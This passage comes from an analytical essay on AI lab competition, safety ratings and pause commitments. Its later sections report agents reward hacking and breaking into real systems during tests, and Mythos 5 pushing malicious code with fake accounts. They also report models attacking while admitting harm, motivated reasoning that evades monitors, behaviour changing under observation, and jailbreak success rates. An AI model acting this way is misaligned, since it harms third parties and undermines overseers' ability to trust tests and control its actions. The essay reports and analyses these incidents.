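| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
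| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, always choosing Safe earns more than always choosing Unsafe if the opponent always chooses Safe, but less if the opponent always chooses Unsafe. The better strategy of the two therefore depends on what a player expects the opponent to do, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Caution by both players is also fragile, because either can win the race by half a step, at little risk, by choosing Unsafe just once.

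Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often, which suggests that the level of risk had some effect. But they took part months later, and 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than the risk they faced.

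The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions had failed. The most reliable predictor in these analyses was the opponent's last move. If a player had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

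The evidence about falling behind itself is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This association was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, they were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Race position still predicted behaviour better than attitudes to risk, which had no detectable effect in any version. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating any of these associations as causal, because each choice depended on the whole history of the race.

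The experiment gives some support to the idea that one lab's haste can make its rivals hurry too, whatever they believe about the risk. But it could not produce a saviour premium, because a careless winner hurt only themselves and so nobody had a reason to win for the sake of safety.

### How far the results apply to founders

Lab founders know their subject well, but their expertise may not protect them from overrating themselves. Zell and colleagues cite a survey at the University of Nebraska in which 94% of the teaching staff rated themselves above-average teachers. Koppel and colleagues mention a study in which couples thought their marriages were better than other people's, and founders may see their labs the same way. Founders also chose to start labs, and this self-selection probably makes them even more confident, as economists have argued about people who start businesses in crowded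 markets.

*Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* summarises a review that found less comparative optimism when people cannot control an event, have experienced it before, get prompt feedback or compare themselves with someone close to them. Founders believe they can influence the risk, and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe or had feedback from one, so little in their situation would correct the bias. Several did compare themselves with former colleagues, which might weaken the bias, although colleagues who have fallen out may not count as close.

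These studies can't identify which individuals are wrong. In Svenson's American group, at least 38% of the people who judged their safety must have been wrong to think they were safer than the median driver, but up to 50% could have been right. Similarly, some labs may be safer than others, but a founder's confidence is weak evidence of which ones are.

The race experiment is even further from the founders' situation. Its participants were pairs of strangers playing for a few pounds, with no staff, customers or regulators to answer to. Their tendency to match an opponent's unsafe choices seems more likely to carry over to founders than the exact size of any effect does.

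### The missing experiment

The studies of self-assessment did not involve a race, and the race experiment did not vary what people believed about their rival's safety. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants whether they had expected their competitor to choose Unsafe more often, but only after the race, when they had already seen what the competitor did. To find out whether thinking oneself safer makes people hurry, researchers would need to change participants' beliefs about a rival's safety while keeping the overall risk fixed.

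Researchers could turn Tan's model into a game in which each participant runs a company, sees the size of the prize and either deploys now or lets the rival deploy. They would randomly assign participants to the groups below. The two companies' average risk is 20% in every group except the plain optimists'. The last two columns show how large the prize must be before a participant deploys, as predicted by Tan's formula with a deployment cost of 10.

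| Group | Own risk | Rival's risk | Prize needed if a disaster costs 50 | Prize needed if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own company safer** | 15% | 25% | 5.9 | 0 |
| **No difference** | 20% | 20% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Rival safer** | 25% | 15% | 20 | 26.7 |
| **Plain optimists** | 5% | 5% | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Real participants might not behave as Tan's model predicts. For instance, they might feel worse about causing a disaster than about failing to prevent one, and so wait longer.

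Adding a group in which both companies have a 15% risk would show how much of the effect comes simply from having a safer company. The formula gives 11.8 for that group, so about nine-tenths of the fall from 12.5 to 5.9 should come from distrust of the rival. The researchers could also let some rivals wait when the participant waits, to see whether fear of a disaster then encourages restraint.

To study what people do when they are mistaken about the risks, the researchers could give each participant an honest but imperfect safety test result for both companies instead of the true risks. By chance, some participants would see their own company score better than an equally safe rival. Comparing them with participants whose companies had the same true risks but who saw different results would isolate the effect of believing one's own company is safer, without deceiving anyone.

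A further version could leave out the test results and have participants do the safety work themselves, perhaps by looking for faults in software. Before deciding when to deploy, they would estimate how well they and their opponent had done. This would show whether people overrate their own safety work and whether those who overrate it deploy sooner.

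## Outside measurements of which lab is safer

People who overrate themselves are sometimes right that they are better than their rivals, so a founder's confidence doesn't settle whether their lab is safer. Outside organisations have tried to find out by grading the companies' safety practices and testing their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and detailed investigations followed.

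### Grades for the companies

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it organised the pause letter that Musk signed in 2023. The graders included Krueger, Trager and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

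The experts worked from public documents and a survey that the companies could answer. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain and decided for themselves how much to weight each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

Anthropic came first, as it had in every earlier edition. The table compares the overall grades of four labs with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and with those in the first edition, from 2024, which appear in the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*.

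| Lab | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| **OpenAI** | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| **Google DeepMind** | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| **xAI** | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest edition, behind Meta and two Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. SSI is missing from the last three editions, so its founders' claim to be safer has no grade at all.

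Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points between editions, when the institute also added two indicators and some of the graders changed. The gap between the top three labs and xAI is much harder to dismiss. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 0.38 points, although the top three have ranked in the same order in three editions with different panels.

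The domain grades for Summer 2026 show where Anthropic's lead comes from.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| **Current harms** | B− | C | C | F |
| **Safety frameworks** | B− | C+ | C | D |
| **Existential safety** | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| **Governance and accountability** | B | C | C− | F |
| **Information sharing** | B+ | B− | B− | D |

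Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI mainly in governance, current harms and information sharing. The two have the same grade for existential safety, the domain closest to what their founders disagreed about. OpenAI narrowly leads in risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more outside testers. The graders criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

### Leading the ranking and being safe enough

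The best overall grade in the Winter 2025 edition was a C+. For existential safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a D, and every other company received an F. The Future of Life Institute wrote that all the companies were racing towards AGI or superintelligence without an explicit plan for controlling it. By the following summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved up to a D+, but graders still called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", partly because detecting a dangerous tendency in a model does not prevent it.

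Russell has suggested that, to be adequately safe, a company should prove it can keep the yearly risk of losing control of its AI below one in a hundred million, which he describes as the requirement for nuclear reactors. Companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or one in three. A lab with a 10% risk would be twice as safe as a rival with a 20% risk, but its risk would still be about ten million times Russell's limit.

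A founder could accept all of this and still argue that, if some lab is going to lead anyway, it is better for that lab to have a D+ than an F. This defence depends on the replacement argument, and it doesn't support Amodei's hope that good choices can make the risks very small.

Of the founders' claims, Musk's gets the least support from the index, which grades xAI much lower than the two labs he meant it to improve on. However, his argument depended on giving an AI the right goal, and the index mostly grades what companies do and publish. An AI that cared about the truth might be safer than xAI's grades suggest. xAI would need to produce evidence of that, and its weak risk assessment makes such evidence harder to find.

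### Tests of the models themselves

Evaluators can also test the models directly instead of assessing company policies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get dangerous help from each. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. These results agree with the index on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but place Google much closer to the bottom.

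Anthropic and OpenAI also do better than their rivals on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 safety benchmarks run by the AI security company Gray Swan. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

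OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The spread among Google's models is several times larger than the gap between Astra and Neon, so a score may reflect the particular model more than the lab that made it.

Safeguards against misuse differ less. In Gray Swan's test of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, which is a simplification, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once 25% of the time against Astra and 69% of the time against Neon. Astra is clearly better, but a persistent attacker would have a reasonable chance against either.

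An attacker can also choose which model to attack. FAR.AI points out in the subtitle of its announcement that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. A careful lab does little to prevent this kind of catastrophe by taking the lead if a careless one keeps selling a model that criminals can use. It might do more by getting the careless lab to copy its safeguards. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, which is close to what Amodei hopes a race to the top will achieve.

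In December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched its own safety index. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves deception by models for later. The index can help compare labs on misuse, but a model could score well and still pursue goals that its makers never intended.

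Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that gives models chances to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But on one task, adding a line saying the benchmark measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line only cut the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating from 57% to 53%.

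peralice calls these results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a lab could rise in the rankings because its models had become better at spotting tests. The founder of that lab would then see the perceived safety gap widen even if its models behaved no better in ordinary use.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating with each other before the attack. Also in July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*).

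Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The tests' instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

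The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered a separate incident on 28 July. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and that nine of those included unauthorised actions, compared with one of the 79 runs that used other models.

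In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had run them without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

The Summer 2026 index had ranked Anthropic first that same month, using evidence up to 3 June. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the index grades a company's practices and AISI observed one model in one unusual setting. But a founder who took the index as proof that their models would behave better than a rival's would have been wrong about this test.

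In October, AISI published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the incident in a simulation where the models could harm nobody. The researchers edited the model's notes to add more and more evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it continued attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. It stopped in most samples only when the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25.

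Mythos 5 often justified its behaviour by claiming, on poor evidence, that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in any other model they tested. Such reasoning could also weaken a lab's own oversight. The researchers report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

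Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Two of the six were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others were from Anthropic. However, when Järviniemi and colleagues simply asked the models whether the person was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions only in Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

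The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of this improvement may be due to its greater awareness that it might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over how much of it came from better training. AISI left OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it so often recognised the simulation. Test awareness therefore makes the newer models, whose safety matters most to the labs' current claims, the hardest to compare.

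Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the July incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports. This is evidence of Anthropic's openness, but it also shows that a lab can identify a problem without fixing it before a model causes an incident.

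Counting incidents would be an unfair way to rank labs, because a short list may mean that a lab is safe or only that it is secretive. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, and a lab that never looked would have had none to announce. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour in September, under a process that an analyst quoted by Chan described as internal and voluntary.

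### What the measurements leave out

None of these ratings estimates the chance of a catastrophe if a particular lab leads. Nobody knows how many percentage points of risk separate a B from a D, because that depends on how much a lab can reduce the risk by being careful, which the founders and their critics dispute.

Ratings also favour labs that disclose more. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 index, more than any other domain. One indicator in the Winter 2025 edition was whether a company had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute attributed the largest gaps between companies partly to limited disclosure. A careful lab that published little would get a poor grade, as SSI could if the institute included it.

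Outsiders can find mistakes in a published safety test, and a company that expects them to look has a reason to do the test properly. The graders were probably right to give credit for disclosure, but some of Anthropic's lead comes from being easier to inspect.

A lab's conduct could change when it is about to build something far more powerful than its rivals have. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety group. The institute also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Several labs have already weakened their pledges to pause. Good practices are weak evidence about what a lab will do in the last months of a race if a few executives can suspend them.

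A lab that cuts corners in a close race might also become careful once it is well ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. The ratings describe labs under today's competitive pressure, but the founders' belief is about what would happen after that pressure changed.

### When two labs each claim to be safer

Suppose two founders each believe that a catastrophe would be 10 percentage points less likely with their own lab ahead than with the other's. At least one of them is wrong. Any true advantage for one lab is an equal disadvantage for the other, so together the founders overestimate their labs' advantages by 20 points. If the first lab is really 4 points safer, its founder overestimates by 6 points, and the second founder, whose lab is 4 points less safe, overestimates by 14.

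If the founders of five labs each think their own lab is safer than the other four, they make 20 such claims, two for each pair of labs. The two claims about a pair can't both be true, so at least ten of the 20 are false, and at most one founder can be right that their lab is the safest. An outsider who knew only that each founder believed this, and had no reason to trust one more than another, would give each at most a 20% chance of being right.

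Founders who each believe their own lab is safer than its rivals could all be right if they define catastrophe differently. One might count a dictatorship under a rival, as Musk did, while another counts only the loss of human control. Safety tests could not settle their disagreement, because it would be partly about whom to trust with power.

When two founders mean the same thing by "safer", each should give the other's opinion some weight. If their estimates deserve equal trust, the average of +10 and −10 is zero, and neither has a safety reason to go first. To still believe in even a 5-point gap, a founder would need a reason to trust their own estimate three times as much as the rival's. Outside ratings could provide one. They give Anthropic's leaders a reasonable case that their lab is safer than xAI, and a much weaker case that it is safer than OpenAI.

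A founder should also revise the belief when a rival improves. If the rival's risk falls by 5 points and the founder's own lab stays the same, the gap shrinks by 5 points. In the earlier example of Tan's model, if the rival's chance of deploying safely rises from 0.8 to 0.85, the worried founder's threshold should rise from 5.6 to 8.3.

In practice the founder sees only evidence of improvement, which is weaker the more easily a careless lab could have produced it. Suppose a founder puts their own lab's risk at 10%. They think the rival is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% risk, or careless, with a 30% risk, so they put its risk at 20% on average, 10 points above their own. The rival's new model then passes a safety test that careful labs pass 90% of the time.

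If careless labs pass only 10% of the time, the chance that the rival is careful rises to 90% and the gap falls to 2 points. If careless labs pass 60% of the time, perhaps because their models detect the test, the chance rises only to 60% and the gap is still 8 points.

Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the index fell from 0.54 to 0.38 points and its lead over Google DeepMind fell from 0.88 to 0.65, but its lead over xAI grew from 1.41 to 2.01. These changes suggest that Anthropic's leaders had slightly less reason than a year before to fear being overtaken by OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and more reason to fear being overtaken by xAI.

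A founder also has to judge both labs by the same standard. If Anthropic's leaders treat Opus 5.5's good behaviour in AISI's simulation as a sign of better training, they can't dismiss an equally good result from Google as test awareness unless they have evidence that the two models differ.

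## The record of releases, delays and changed commitments

If believing that one's own lab is safer than its rivals speeds up AI development, a lab whose leaders believe this should sometimes have hurried or dropped a precaution because they thought a rival was less careful. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of reason for rewriting its promise to pause. Later that year it also slowed down, partly in response to a rival's safety failure.

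### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, said the full model was too dangerous to release, and then released it in stages over the rest of the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for withholding it. Both later co-founded Anthropic.

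Anthropic also delayed the release of its first model, Claude. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in a September 2022 paper but did not release it.

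OpenAI's founders had wanted somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first, but their most successful product, ChatGPT, made Google move faster after its release in November 2022. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. The same week, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

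The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped speed up the launch without releasing anything. Anthropic avoided starting a public race by holding Claude back for most of a year, but the delay could not stop OpenAI from starting one.

### How Anthropic reached the front

The table lists Anthropic's main decisions that bear on speed.

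| Date | Moved faster | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Spring 2022** | Trained the first Claude | Kept it for research |
| **March 2023** | Released Claude | None |
| **September 2023** | None | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| **March 2024** | Released Claude 3 Opus, ahead of GPT-4 on most benchmarks Anthropic published | None |
| **February 2026** | Dropped the promise to pause | None |
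| **April 2026** | Announced Claude Mythos Preview | Limited it to selected partners |
| **June 2026** | Released Claude Fable 5 to the public | Called for a coordinated slowdown |
| **By September 2026** | None | Paused some training and promised access to outside evaluators |
| **November 2026** | Released Claude Fable 5.2, with a record score | Put off its next big training run |

By 2024 Anthropic was advancing the public frontier of AI rather than just keeping up with it. Its safety and commercial aims often conflicted in 2026. The Next Web notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June, called for frontier labs to slow down together on 5 June, and released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It had the best score on all the major benchmarks when it came out, and for a short time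 no other company sold the public a model as capable.

The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, compared with most of a year for the first Claude. Withholding a model from customers also slows a lab less than it once did, because a lab in 2026 can still use an unreleased model for research, while a chatbot in 2022 could do little to help build its successor.

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

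### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying any model that approached a level before the required safeguards were ready.

Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

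In the document that governs its decisions about catastrophic risk, Anthropic justifies weakening a promise to stop by its belief that it is safer than its rivals. This is the most direct link between that belief and speed on the public record. Someone who simply expected AI to go well would not have needed the argument. Anthropic admitted that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it weakened the promise in anticipation of careless rivals.

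The new policy still promises delay in two situations, both of which apply only to highly capable models, meaning ones that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
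- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay for as long as it needs to match their precautions.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These rules closely match the formal models. A founder in Tan's model returns to caution when a rival can't deploy for a long time, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back when they can see each other doing the same. But the rules give little guidance for Anthropic's usual situation, in which it has several close competitors of uneven quality. An eight-day lead is unlikely to count as significant, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety.

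Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund examined the change for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old promise always had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if others were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others are careful or it has a clear lead.

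Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a stop. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund still worry most that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk will alarm people less than a pause would.

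The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low, whatever other labs did. The revision lets Anthropic justify proceeding partly on the grounds that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, provided that its board and the trust that helps govern it approve the reasoning. A lab could make that argument for a very dangerous model as long as its rivals' models were more dangerous.

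Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That condition doesn't depend on what rivals do, but he gave no threshold for it and named nobody outside the company to judge whether it had been met.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes a harsher view from Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute. He said all the labs succumb to the incentives, and Anthropic was just the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

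### Improving at twice the pace

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

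Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The 1.4 figure is therefore poor evidence of how much the whole field has sped up, or of whether Anthropic caused it to.

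METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab that feared careless rivals would want to withhold such information, but so would any company with trade secrets.

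METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

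Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic must pursue its published goals for security, monitoring and testing once a model reaches the threshold for automated research. The company doesn't have to stop unless one of the two conditions for delay applies.

### Slowing down in 2026

On 18 August 2026, after AI agents from several labs had broken into outside systems over the summer, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work. Anthropic did not immediately do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had already disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations.

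Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had given its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineers had begun moving in April, and that Anthropic had also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

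In August, Anthropic presented itself as safer than OpenAI on an issue where it soon had to take similar measures. One statement to a reporter is weak evidence, but it shows how a lab's trust in its own safeguards can lead it to delay precautions as well as release models sooner.

In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whether or not other labs did the same. That month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

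Anthropic announced its largest delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that include alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. This wait delays a use that withholding a model from customers would still allow.

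Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less substantial compared with METR's estimate. At twice the earlier pace, a year's work yields an extra year of progress by the old standard. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about twelve weeks of progress by that standard, less than a quarter of the extra year. In practice, it can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

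The commercial cost could still be large. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three to four times. If the delay set back all of Anthropic's tenfold growth by six weeks, its revenue on any later date would be 23% lower. That is an upper limit, because Anthropic would keep selling its current models.

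Some readers doubted that the pause was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" by every frontier company instead of one-off decisions.

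### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine complaints against Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces them along with Amodei's reply.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that predates the call for pacing |
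| Dropping the promise to pause; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Changes needed for flexibility |
| Telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained its models' hacking; saying "you can't do safety from second place"; drafting a bill that would override much state law | Could have been handled better |

Amodei responded with his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it money. It had supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. It had put very strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed Mythos. It had quarrelled with the Pentagon, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China and pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these actions far outweighed Calvin's items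 and said he was proud of the overall record.

Mowshowitz accepts that these steps required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. But Calvin's first four complaints concern Anthropic's speed, while most of Amodei's examples concern misuse, regulation and who may buy the technology. Only the delay of Mythos slowed a release, and nothing in Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's list slowed capability research. The November delay was a better response to Calvin than anything Amodei could cite in October.

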